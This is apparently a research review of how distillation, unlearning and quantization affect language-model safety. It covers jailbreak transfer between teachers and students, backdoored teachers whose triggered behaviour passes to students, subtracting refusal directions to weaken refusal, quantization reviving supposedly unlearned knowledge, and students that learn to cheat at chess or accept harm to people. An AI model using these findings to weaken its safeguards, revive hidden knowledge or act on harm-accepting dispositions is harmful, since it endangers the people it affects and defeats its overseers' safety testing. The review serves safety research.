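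## Teaching a student to refuse from its teacher's answers

Harmless training data contain no examples of the teacher refusing. To pass refusal on to the student, a developer can send the teacher harmful requests and train the student on its answers. But refusals are short and similar, so they contain little information about why the teacher refused.

### What a refusal leaves open

Suppose the training data consist of 1,000 harmful requests in English, Spanish and Hindi, each followed by "I can't help with that." At least three rules would reproduce these answers perfectly:

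| Rule | Training requests | Harmful request in Swahili | Harmless question about killing a frozen program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse if the answer would help someone do harm | Refuses | Refuses | Answers |
| Refuse if the request contains a dangerous word in a familiar language | Refuses | Answers | Refuses |
| Refuse everything | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

The training loss can't distinguish between these rules. When the student trains on the teacher's written answers, the loss is the cross-entropy with the teacher's tokens as targets. A student that assigns 98% probability to the first word of the refusal has a loss of −ln 0.98 = 0.02 on that word, whichever rule it uses. Which rule it learns depends on what it could already do and on which changes to its weights lower the loss fastest.

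Better data exclude some of the rules the student could learn. Harmless requests with ordinary answers would exclude the rule of refusing everything, and examples in more languages would make it harder for the student to rely on a list of dangerous words. The teacher's probabilities would also help, although some commercial teachers return only text. If a teacher gives a refusing word a probability of 99% after one request and 60% after another, the second request is probably closer to the boundary between refusing and answering.

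### Training on refusals in ten languages

*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* describes a direct test of whether students can learn to refuse from their teacher's answers. The researchers gave OpenAI's o1-mini about 28,000 prompts in ten languages from the XSafety collection. They then trained three chat models on the prompts and o1-mini's answers, using LoRA and two passes through the data. o1-mini's token probabilities aren't available, so the students learned only from its text.

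The test used 3,150 harmful prompts from another collection, MultiJail, also in ten languages. Only English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali appear in both collections, so six of the ten test languages were missing from the training data. GPT-4o classified each answer as safe, unsafe or invalid. The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the prompts.

| Student | Unsafe before training | After training on all answers, average of repeated runs | After training on simple refusals only |
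| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 12.4% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 19.7% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.6% | 4.0% |

Only two of the three students became less safe, although the researchers conclude that all three did. Llama's rate of unsafe answers rose to 13.9% in the run they feature but fell below its starting rate in the other three. They report an average of 12.73% across the four runs, but the listed results average 12.37%. Llama's share of safe answers did fall, from 77.3% to an average of 73.4%, because more of its answers were invalid.

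The rise in Gemma is large and consistent. It was nearly as large when the researchers trained all the weights (19.8%) as in the featured LoRA run (21.6%). Unsafe answers also rose in larger models, from 4.8% to 11.6% in Gemma-3-12B and from 3.2% to 11.6% in Llama-2-13B, though by less than one point in Qwen3-14B.

Results in unfamiliar languages varied by student, which would make sense if the training data were consistent with several rules. Before training, 87% of Qwen's answers in Swahili were invalid. Training reduced that rate by about 10%, but unsafe answers rose correspondingly, so Qwen wrote better Swahili but didn't refuse in it. Llama's unsafe answers fell by about three points in both Swahili and Javanese.

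One example suggests that a student can pick up the cautious tone of a safe answer without learning to refuse. When asked in Korean about carrying out a terrorist attack, the teacher, o1-mini, refused in a few sentences. The trained Llama student gave safety precautions and ended with a warning about the law, but did not refuse.

### Three explanations for the lost safety

The researchers' first explanation is the teacher's more nuanced answers. When asked whether Hitler had any good ideas, o1-mini discussed the question at length and concluded that the harm far outweighed any benefit. The trained Gemma opened with a similar condemnation, then listed themes that had appealed to Germans at the time, including antisemitism. The researchers call answers like o1-mini's "boundary" answers because they are safe but engage closely with harmful material. A judge model classified 33.1% of the teacher's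 answers as boundary answers, 57.2% as simple refusals and 9.7% as neither.

Training only on the simple refusals lowered the rate of unsafe answers in all three students compared with training on everything, and brought Llama and Qwen below their starting rates. This explanation has the best support of the three, because the researchers changed the data and the result changed. But besides nuance, the selection also seems to have removed the answers labeled "neither", which include any in which the teacher complied with a harmful request. Dropping even a few of those could matter. The smaller set also meant about 43% less training.

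Another problem with the improvement is that MultiJail contains only harmful prompts, so a student that refused everything would get a perfect score. The students scored about the same on school mathematics after either kind of training, so they hadn't started refusing ordinary problems. But harmless questions that sound dangerous would be a better test of whether they refuse too much.

The second explanation is that distillation amplifies the teacher's own weaknesses. It rests on an analogy with studies in which students became more gender-biased than their teachers. The researchers could test it by checking whether the students fail mainly on the same prompts as o1-mini, or on similar ones.

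They consider the third explanation the most important: catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities during training on a narrow new task. All three students lost 5 to 8 points in school mathematics. But training on simple refusals lowered the mathematics scores about as much while making Llama and Qwen safer, so a general loss of ability alone doesn't explain the loss of safety.

Some of the damage may have little to do with refusals. Budathoki and colleagues found that fine-tuning Gemma-2-2B on everyday instructions also made it much less safe. Training the same students on an equal number of harmless answers would show how much damage fine-tuning itself does. Nobody measured the students' activations, so it is also unknown whether their refusal directions weakened or prompts in the new languages failed to activate those directions.

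Access to the teacher's probabilities might not have helped. The researchers cite an anonymous paper, then under review, in which distilling from a teacher's probabilities damaged safety more than distilling from its text.

### Similar representations and shared weaknesses

Even when the student never sees the teacher refuse, imitation can make the two models more alike internally. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, measured this with a method that works for models of different widths. They ran 10,000 harmless prompts through both models and recorded the activation at the last token, four-fifths of the way through the layers. For each prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts with the closest activations in each model. The similarity is

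m = links found in both models / links found in at least one

A link connects a prompt to one of its 100 neighbors. If the two models share 44 of each prompt's 100 neighbors, m = 44/(100 + 100 − 44) = 0.28. If they share 59, m = 59/141 = 0.42. Two unrelated lists of 100 neighbors would share about one by chance.

Angell and colleagues first compared 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using more than 10,000 disguised harmful requests. In all of the most similar pairs, requests that worked well on one model tended to work on the other. Some dissimilar pairs also shared many weaknesses.

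Angell and colleagues then distilled three teachers into students from other families: an 8B Llama-3.1 into a 7B Qwen-2.5, a 7B Qwen-2.5 into a 3B Llama-3.2, and a 27B Gemma-2 into a 14B Qwen-2.5. Each student trained on its teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, but on none of its teacher's answers to harmful requests. To preserve the student's refusals, they added 5,120 refusals that it had generated before distillation.

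Similarity rose sharply early in training and then leveled off. The largest increase was in the Gemma–Qwen pair, from 0.28 to 0.42, and the other increases were 0.10 to 0.12. Distillation within one family, such as from a larger Llama to a smaller one, hardly changed similarity. Models in a family often share training data or come from the same parent model, so they may already be about as similar as distillation can make them.

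In all three pairs, attacks that were strong against the student after distillation also worked better on the teacher. This was true for existing attacks and for new ones fitted to the student. Angell and colleagues conclude that the students inherited their teachers' vulnerabilities.

The measurements don't quite establish that the student inherits its teacher's weaknesses. They start with attacks that work on the student and count how many also work on the teacher. Suppose 100 attacks work on a student and 40 of them also work on its teacher. If distillation makes the student more resistant, so that only 50 still work on it and 35 of those work on the teacher, the share that works on the teacher rises from 40% to 70%, even though the student has gained no new weaknesses. A test of inheritance would start with attacks that work on the teacher but not on the student, then count how many work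 on the student after distillation.

A student could still plausibly inherit its teacher's mistakes. If the teacher represents some disguised harmful requests much like harmless ones, a student that learns to group requests the same way may do so too. It may also learn to separate harmful from harmless requests as accurately as the teacher does. High similarity between the teacher's and student's representations is therefore no evidence that the student is safe. The similarity measure here also used only harmless prompts at one layer, so it could entirely miss a change in refusal.

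### What the teacher knows but doesn't show

A model that refuses to explain something usually still contains the knowledge to explain it. Researchers have studied such hidden knowledge mostly through unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. They usually test unlearning through relearning, fine-tuning the model on the removed subject and measuring how fast the knowledge returns. If the model relearns the subject much faster than a model that never had the knowledge learns it, the unlearning only suppressed the knowledge.

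Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used this test to distinguish what a model does from what its weights contain. They trained a reference model on English and Korean text, and a second model, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained two students to match the oracle's output probabilities, one starting as a copy of the reference model and the other starting from random weights.

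Both students ended up with nearly the same outputs as the oracle. When the researchers fine-tuned them on Korean, the student that started with the reference model's weights recovered the language quickly, while the randomly initialized student learned it about as slowly as the oracle. The same happened in arithmetic, when the oracle knew addition and subtraction but not multiplication and division.

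This is unusually clear evidence that two models can behave alike but differ internally. Training on the outputs of a model that had never learned Korean almost completely suppressed the ability to use it, but the copied weights still supported Korean.

In practice no oracle exists, so Lee and colleagues created a teacher by suppressing the unwanted ability with one of three standard unlearning methods, then distilled it into a randomly initialized student. The students generally resisted relearning better than their teachers, in some cases nearly as well as a model that had never trained on the unwanted data.

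The exception was arithmetic with RMU, which pushes activations on the unwanted subject toward a random vector. RMU suppressed multiplication poorly, and the student relearned it quickly. A teacher's probabilities can contain information that its answers don't show. Suppose a teacher never answers 7 × 8 correctly but still gives "56" a probability of 2% and several other numbers 0.1% each. A student that matches these probabilities learns that 56 is more likely than those other numbers.

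Training from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. They call this UNDO. Each weight θ becomes

θ′ = (1 − α) · θ + α · β · N

N is a random starting weight, α sets the amount of damage, and β sets the strength of the noise. With α = 0.6, β = 0.1 and N = −0.3, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.4 · 0.5 − 0.06 · 0.3 = 0.182. The damaged model then trains on the undamaged model's outputs until it recovers 95% of its performance on the abilities worth keeping.

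More damage slowed relearning but made the repair take longer. At its strongest, UNDO matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation. Changing α had a much larger effect than changing β, which suggests that shrinking the old weights mattered more than adding noise to them.

The evidence from a realistic model is weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. It slowed relearning but lowered accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU by 4.88%, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off. They attribute this result to the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining.

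The students in the multilingual experiment were pretrained chat models whose weights already contained knowledge of harmful subjects. Training them on refusals could suppress this knowledge but wouldn't remove it, judging by the Korean experiment in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, which doesn't cover refusal itself. Only a student that starts from random or badly damaged weights has a chance of refusing because it lacks the knowledge to answer.

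### How much protection does a fresh start give?

In a personal account, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Bruce Lee doubts that any unlearning method that uses little compute can withstand a determined attacker, because abilities share weights and removing one means rebuilding much of the network. He also speculates that distilling a model that only pretends to be aligned into a fresh student might produce a model that really is aligned, since the student would learn only what the teacher displays.

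The safety of this method depends on the teacher never displaying hidden harmful behavior during distillation. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a deliberately compromised teacher behaved harmfully only when a prompt contained a hidden trigger, and some of the distillation prompts contained it. The student learned the triggered behavior but refused ordinary harmful requests more often than before, so a standard safety test would have shown an improvement.

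What a student inherits also depends on the kind of teacher output it is trained on. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) tested teachers that refused almost perfectly whenever a trigger appeared. Students trained on the teachers' sampled text inherited little of this behavior, while students trained on the teachers' output probabilities could inherit substantially more. The paper warns against relying on distillation to keep hidden properties from passing to the student. The result also applies to safeguards, because a student trained on a teacher's ordinary text might never learn a refusal that the teacher gives only in response to some rare kind of attack.

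Suppressing knowledge in the teacher as harshly as possible doesn't help either. In *DUET* (2026), when unlearning had severely damaged a teacher's general ability, its students forgot the target knowledge poorly and also lost general knowledge.

Two studies of relearning support Lee's view that keeping knowledge out of the weights is better than suppressing it later. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that a 1.8-billion-parameter model unlearned with RMU needed one-thirteenth as many training tokens to recover its medical knowledge as a model pretrained without medical tokens needed to acquire it. The gap grew with model size.

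But a model that has seen little of a subject can still learn it fast. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pretrained a one-billion-parameter model without most medical documents. It needed about 100,000 tokens of medical text to match a model trained on everything, or 150,000 after RMU was applied. A model trained against medical text once every 50 steps throughout pretraining needed 2.09 million. Suppression that begins before the knowledge forms can therefore delay later learning more than leaving out most of the documents does.

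### Rounding can bring suppressed knowledge back

Like the student that started with the reference model's weights, pruned and quantized models inherit whatever the original model had suppressed. Compression may even undo that suppression without retraining.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested this on models that had learned BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. They tried two ways of unlearning the texts. Gradient ascent makes the text less probable, and negative preference optimization treats it as the worse answer in preference training. They ran each method alone and with one of two constraints meant to protect other abilities. These are the scores for reproducing passages from the novels, where 100 is a perfect match:

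| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent, KL constraint | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Preference method, KL constraint | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| Gradient ascent, continued training on other text | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, no constraint | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

At full precision, the models trained with constrained methods kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they should have forgotten, but after 4-bit rounding they kept 83%. Unconstrained gradient ascent avoided this recovery only because it destroyed the model. A model that had never trained on the novels scored 14.3 at full precision and 13.6 at 4 bits, so the knowledge that reappeared after rounding was already in the other models. Quantizing with AWQ or GPTQ gave similar results on the news articles.

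Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect to how small the changes are. To protect other abilities, unlearning moves each weight very little, often by less than the step between the values that 4-bit storage allows. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.8. With their formula, the step is 0.8/2³ = 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.8/2⁷ = 0.00625 at 8 bits. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.23 to 0.24, both values round to 0.2 at 4 bits, and the change disappears. At 8 bits they round to about 0.231 and 0.238, so most of the change remains.

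This explanation is probably incomplete. A change of 0.01 pushes about one weight in ten across a rounding boundary, and that weight moves by 0.1. Rounding therefore replaces many small changes with a few large ones. The quantized models before and after unlearning agree on most weights, but the theory doesn't show why the remaining differences have so little effect.

A method that changes the weights more should survive 4-bit rounding better. Zhang and colleagues tested this by using a higher learning rate on the parts of the model most relevant to the novels. With gradient ascent and the KL constraint, the score barely changed after rounding (16.6 before, 16.4 after). But the method can do severe damage, and in one version the score on TruthfulQA fell from 35.1 to 0.2.

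Later work found less costly remedies:

- *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) reports that concentrating the changes in LoRA matrices, and merging them into the model before rounding, preserved much more of the forgetting than full fine-tuning did.
- *KUDA* (2026), which alters the model's internal representations, showed no consistent recovery at 8 or 4 bits.
- *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) kept memorization low at 4 bits, though not unchanged. One score on the news articles rose by 9.4 points to 28.8, still below the 35.4 of a model retrained without them.

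Quantization therefore doesn't always restore suppressed knowledge. It depends on how the unlearning changed the weights.

Safety training also modifies pretrained weights, so rounding might partly undo it in the same way. It clearly doesn't always do so, since Kadadekar's 4-bit GGUF models refused about as often as the originals. But some of the AWQ and GPTQ versions lost most of their refusals and no text quality, as expected if rounding had removed the safety training and left the pretrained abilities alone. Researchers could test this by comparing how far safety training moved each weight with the size of the rounding step, and by checking whether quantization moved the weights back toward those of the base model.

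## How a teacher's dispositions pass through harmless data

A teacher can change how a student responds to harm even when none of the training answers concern harm. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) found that a model trained on another model's lists of numbers can acquire that model's favorite animal. Later studies found similar transfer of weakened refusal and of a readiness to accept harm to people. Developers usually filter harmful text out of distillation data, but this would not remove the harmless text that transmits these traits.

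### Preferences in lists of numbers

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the main experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They gave a teacher model a system prompt saying that it loved cats, then asked it to continue sequences such as 378, 232, 489, 550. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tuned a student, a copy of the same model without the cat prompt, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. When asked for its favorite animal, the student named cats more often than before the fine-tuning.

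Cloud and colleagues also saw transfer through computer code and written reasoning, and a teacher with broadly harmful behavior passed that behavior on too. Transfer depended on the starting model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that a preference for owls passed between copies of the same model but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

Dubiński and colleagues extended the result to more complicated behavior. They steered a teacher to cheat at chess by adding a vector to its activations as it ran. Students trained on this teacher's number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model. Students of teachers steered with random vectors did so in at most 7.3%, so the effect depended on the particular vector. In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. The student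 did the same for 23.5% of such prompts and for none with men's names, although its training data contained no names or French.

### Why imitation pulls a student toward its teacher

Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical argument for the role of the shared start, and it is short for squared error. Let θ₀ be the weights of the starting model. Training moves the teacher a small step Δ, to θ₀ + Δ. The student starts at θ₀ and learns to match the teacher's outputs f on some input, which can be anything:

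L(θ) = ½ ‖f(θ) − f(θ₀ + Δ)‖²

Let J be the matrix of derivatives at θ₀, which records how fast each output changes as each weight changes. For a small step, the teacher's outputs differ from the starting model's by about JΔ. The gradient of the student's loss at θ₀ is then

∇L = Jᵀ (f(θ₀) − f(θ₀ + Δ)) ≈ −JᵀJΔ

Gradient descent with learning rate η moves the student by δ = −η∇L ≈ ηJᵀJΔ. The dot product of this step with the teacher's is

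Δ · δ ≈ η ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so to first order the student can't move against the teacher's step, whatever the input. Suppose the teacher's step came from lowering some loss R, such as one that falls as the model's preference for owls grows, so that Δ = −α∇R. The student's step then changes R by about ∇R · δ = −(η/α) ‖JΔ‖². To first order, the student's loss on owls therefore falls or stays the same, even if the student trains only on numbers.

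A model with two weights, a and b, might output 2a + b on a harmless input. The teacher's training raises a by 0.1 and lowers b by 0.1, so its output rises by 0.1. With η = 0.1, the student's weights change by 0.1 · (2, 1) · 0.1 = (0.02, 0.01). The student raises b although the teacher lowered it, but the dot product of the teacher's and student's steps is still positive, at 0.002 − 0.001 = 0.001. If the teacher had lowered b by 0.2, its output would not have changed and neither would the student's weights.

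The argument fails if the student and teacher start from different weights. The difference between their outputs then reflects every difference between the two models, and the teacher's small step may be a tiny part of that.

Even when teacher and student start from the same weights, the result covers only one small step and doesn't rule out zero transfer. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) mainly studies quantum neural networks, but it also tests how much of a teacher's hidden change ordinary networks pass on through an unrelated task. Zhang and Chen trained networks to recognize both digits and clothing, then trained the teachers to confuse trousers with sandals. Students with the same starting weights were trained to match only the teachers' outputs for digits. Small convolutional networks passed on almost none of the confusion, while a narrow MLP passed on about 41%.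 In the convolutional networks, the weight changes that caused the confusion had almost no effect on the digit outputs.

Real distillation takes thousands of steps, and J changes during them. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the pull lasts. They trained a teacher to recognize digits, and trained a student from the same random start to match three of the teacher's outputs that had nothing to do with digits, using images of random noise. The student still reached 55% accuracy on digits, where guessing gives 10%. The cosine between its updates and those that would have taught it digits averaged only 0.0075 but was positive on 78% of steps. When the researchers removed the part of each update that pointed toward learning digits, accuracy fell to 10%, though the student matched the teacher's three outputs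 as well as before. This is strong evidence that the small alignment causes the transfer, but only in a very small network.

*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) derives the corresponding result for language models, which train on probabilities instead of squared error. A matrix that also depends on the model's token probabilities replaces JᵀJ. The dot product still can't be negative on average, but sampling text from the teacher adds random noise. In the paper's experiments, a student trained on the teacher's full probabilities recovered the teacher's steering vector almost exactly from a few hundred number sequences. A student trained only on the sampled numbers was still well short of that accuracy after tens of thousands of sequences. Distillation that uses a teacher's probabilities may therefore pass on hidden traits more efficiently than training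 on its text.

### How much the shared start matters

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested whether teacher and student really need the same starting weights. They used Pythia, a family of small research models available with different random starts and different orders of training data. They counted the runs in which a student of a biased teacher favored the animal more than every control student did, and measured the rise in probability in those runs:

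| What teacher and student share | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Random start only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Dispositions transferred between unrelated models far more often than expected by chance, so the teacher and student don't need a shared starting point, though having one makes the effect much larger.

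Some transfer through numbers is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it rose and then fell as they increased the size of the LoRA matrices, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. But Tang, Anand and Paulo found transfer with full training in a 160-million-parameter model, so transfer doesn't require LoRA. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, transfer also depended on the system prompt. One Qwen student named wolves in 50.4% of answers under the system prompt it had trained with, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt, close to the untrained model's 8.9%. A preference for wolves that depends on one system prompt is weak evidence of what happens when developers distill a product, and experiments on refusal are more informative.

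### Teachers with weakened refusal

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, made teachers less likely to refuse and measured how much of the change reached their students. The teachers were Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers computed each model's refusal direction and subtracted a fraction of it at eight middle layers as the model generated text. They tested five fractions, from 5% to 25%.

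At each strength, the teacher answered 1,000 harmless prompts. The researchers discarded repetitive or broken answers and trained a fresh copy of the same model on the rest, using LoRA on weights stored in 4 bits. A control student trained with the same settings on the unsteered teacher's answers. GPT-4.1 then judged every model's responses to 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench.

The transfer ratio compares the student's rise in attack success with the teacher's:

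τ = (student of steered teacher − control student) / (steered teacher − unsteered teacher)

At a strength of 20%, the attack success rate on the Qwen teacher rose from 4% to 83%. The rate was 41% on its student and 6% on the control student, so τ = (41 − 6)/(83 − 4) = 35/79 = 0.44.

| Strength | Llama teacher | Llama student | Llama τ | Qwen teacher | Qwen student | Qwen τ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
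| 0% | 1% | 2% | | 4% | 6% | |
| 5% | 4% | 3% | 0.33 | 5% | 7% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 14% | 1% | −0.08 | 23% | 12% | 0.32 |
| 15% | 45% | 5% | 0.07 | 59% | 25% | 0.35 |
| 20% | 94% | 25% | 0.25 | 83% | 41% | 0.44 |
| 25% | 97% | 33% | 0.32 | 92% | 60% | 0.61 |

The ratios at 5% mean little, because the teachers had barely changed and one extra answer out of 100 can change τ a lot. At higher strengths, Qwen's students became steadily less safe as their teacher did, but Llama's students stayed about as safe as the control until their teacher answered nearly everything, then jumped to 25%. König and colleagues suggest that Llama's safety training resists the signal up to a threshold, while Qwen's is weaker.

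The shape of the teachers' own curves could explain much of this difference more simply. Attack success doesn't rise in proportion to steering. Llama's teacher went from 14% to 94% between strengths of 10% and 20%, so a student that inherits only part of the steering can stay below the steep part of the curve. One can estimate the inherited share by finding the strength at which the teacher would have had the student's attack success. Qwen's four students from 10% upward match teachers steered at about 7%, 10%, 12.5% and 15%, which is 61% to 69% of their own teachers' steering. This share hardly changed, though τ nearly doubled. Llama's last two students inherited an estimated 59% and 52%. The estimate for its student at 15% is 37%, but that is based on only five answers. These estimates are rough, with only six points per curve, but they suggest that the two families may have inherited similar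 shares of the steering.

There are two reasons to be careful about applying the result to compressed models. The students were as large as their teachers and started as copies of them, which is the most favorable case for transfer but unusual in practice. König and colleagues also didn't steer any teacher along a random direction. The control student rules out fine-tuning itself as the cause, but steering in any direction might make a teacher's writing worse, and training on worse writing might weaken refusal. This concern is greatest for Llama at the highest strength, where 19% of the teacher's outputs were degenerate. Qwen's outputs had no such failures, so its results are more convincing.

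### Correct answers from teachers that accept harm

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) tested a more realistic case, with large teachers, small students from other model families and ordinary training questions. They gave two versions of Qwen3-32B opposite dispositions by training them on 22 short stories that each end at a decision. One version learned to continue the stories with the choice that accepts harm to people, and the other with the choice that avoids it. During this training, they pushed each model's activations toward the opposite choice to make its disposition more robust.

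In ManagerBench, a model acting as an agent must choose between its assigned goal and avoiding a stated risk of harm to people. The original Qwen3-32B avoided harm in 50.6% of scenarios, the harm-accepting version in 24.9% and the harm-avoiding version in 56.3%. The training did not significantly change either version's general ability or how often it complied with harmful requests.

The teachers then answered science and mathematics questions with step-by-step reasoning. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every version of the teacher had answered correctly at least once, and trained students on the correct answers. Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 58.7% of scenarios after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher, 45.6% after learning from the untrained teacher, and 31.0% after learning from the harm-accepting teacher. For Granite-4.1-8B, an IBM model, the rates were 51.5%, 44.7% and 28.1%.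 The harm-avoiding and harm-accepting teachers were 31 points apart, and their students were about 28 points apart for Qwen and 23 for Granite, so most of the difference passed to the students. Ministral-8B, the third student, showed the same order.

Granite is the better test of transfer between families, because Qwen2.5 comes from the same developer as the teachers. The students may also have learned something broader than an attitude to harm, because those that avoided harm more often also gave up their goal more often in control scenarios, where only property was at risk.

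### The tokens on which the teachers differ

Tang and Yen looked for divergence tokens to find out what in the answers carried the disposition. They gave both teachers the same text up to some point in an answer and compared their most probable next tokens. A divergence token is one that is most probable for the teacher that wrote the answer but not for the other teacher. Suppose the harm-avoiding teacher wrote "The pressure will hold". If its most probable token after "will" is "hold" and the other teacher's is "spread", "hold" is a divergence token there. Elsewhere, "hold" may be the most probable token for both teachers, and then it is not a divergence token.

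Only about 2% of tokens were divergent, and most were ordinary words or formatting. The researchers trained new students on the same answers but left the divergent tokens out of the loss. As a control, they left out the same number of randomly chosen tokens on which the teachers agreed.

| Student | Tokens left out | Harm avoided, harm-avoiding teacher | Harm avoided, harm-accepting teacher | Gap |
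| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 58.7% | 31.0% | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Random | 58.1% | 31.0% | 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Divergent | 51.3% | 31.7% | 19.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | None | 51.5% | 28.1% | 23.5 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Random | 53.6% | 27.5% | 26.1 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Divergent | 46.3% | 36.8% | 9.5 |

Leaving out the divergent tokens cut the gap by more than half in Granite and by over a quarter in Qwen, while accuracy on new science questions barely changed. A few tokens therefore carry a disproportionate amount of the signal. In Qwen, though, nearly all the change came from the student of the harm-avoiding teacher, and the student of the harm-accepting teacher was no safer than before.

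In earlier work with number sequences, Schrodi and colleagues almost stopped transfer by masking the tokens where the teachers' most probable choices differed. Masking may leave more of the teacher's influence in longer answers, because a single different word can change the rest of an explanation. The mask excludes that word from the loss, but the student still trains on everything after it. The teachers can also agree on the most probable token but give it different probabilities, and the mask doesn't cover those tokens.

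Paraphrasing the answers didn't remove the gap either. Tang and Yen had each of the three untrained student models rewrite the teachers' answers, then trained all three students on each rewritten set. In all nine combinations of rewriter and student, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher still avoided harm more often. The choice of rewriter also affected the results. With answers from the harm-avoiding teacher, Qwen2.5-7B's harm avoidance rose by 11.4 points from its untrained level when Granite rewrote them and fell by 10.1 when Ministral did.

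### Teachers that only score the student's text

In Tang and Yen's experiments, on-policy distillation also passed on the teacher's disposition, even though the student never reads the teacher's writing in this method. The students wrote their own answers to 6,943 questions, and a Qwen3-32B teacher scored each token. Students scored by the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm in 28.4% of scenarios (Qwen2.5-7B) and 33.4% (Granite), compared with 35.8% and 42.5% for students scored by the harm-avoiding teacher. These gaps of 7 and 9 points are statistically significant but much smaller than when students trained on the teacher's written answers. In Qwen2.5-7B, almost all of the effect came from the harm-accepting teacher, since students scored by an untrained teacher avoided harm in 35.5% of scenarios.

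Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found the reverse order when teacher and student started as the same model. They fine-tuned teachers on bad advice in one field, such as medicine, then distilled them into students using harmless prompts. On-policy distillation passed on more of the harmful behavior than fine-tuning on the teacher's text did. The teacher determined which kinds of task the behavior spread to, and the choice of prompts determined how strongly it spread. Distilling from a well-behaved teacher also restored good behavior broadly.

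### Weaker transfer, and no clear effect on refusal

The effect varies with the teacher. When Tang and Yen repeated the main experiment with Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, the two versions of the teacher were 27 points apart in harm avoidance, nearly as far apart as the Qwen versions. Yet the Granite students hardly differed. The Qwen2.5-7B students differed in the expected direction, but the student of the untrained teacher didn't always fall between them. Only the Ministral students, whose base model comes from the same developer as the teacher, kept the full order, with smaller gaps than under the Qwen teachers. Tang and Yen didn't look for the cause.

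The students also didn't differ consistently in how often they refused harmful requests on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. The teachers' refusals hadn't changed significantly either, so there was little to pass on, and the result doesn't show that refusal resists transfer. The study is therefore evidence about how models weigh harm when acting as agents, and refusal tests would not have detected the change.

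Later preference training made the problem even easier to miss. Tang and Yen applied direct preference optimization with general safety data to students of the harm-accepting and untrained teachers. The HarmBench attack success rate fell to between 0.5% and 7% in all the students. Harm avoidance also rose, but the gap between the two teachers' students only narrowed from 14.6 to 12.8 points in Qwen2.5-7B and from 16.6 to 7.0 in Granite. The Qwen student of the harm-accepting teacher then had a lower attack success rate (4%) than the other Qwen student (7%), though it accepted harm to people more often.

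### Shared weights or information in the text

These results fit two accounts of how a disposition passes through harmless data. On the first, the data pass on the disposition only to a model with nearly the same weights as the teacher, because matching the teacher's outputs reproduces the hidden change only in such a model. On the second, the text contains information about the teacher, such as cautious word choice, that any capable model can learn from.

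The evidence that transfer depends on shared weights is strongest when the training data is numbers. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, added the same random noise to the weights of teacher and student. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model. The noise should have obscured the preference if numbers carried it through meaningful associations, such as the link between cats and nine lives. This suggests that much of the signal passes through accidental connections that two copies of a model share.

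But number sequences still contain some information that other models can use. Tang, Anand and Paulo replaced a teacher's sequences with random numbers that appeared about as often as in the teacher's answers but had no other pattern. Training on these numbers preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer between identical Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in the OLMo family. Any student can learn a difference in how often numbers appear, but a student whose weights differ from the teacher's may not connect it to the same animal.

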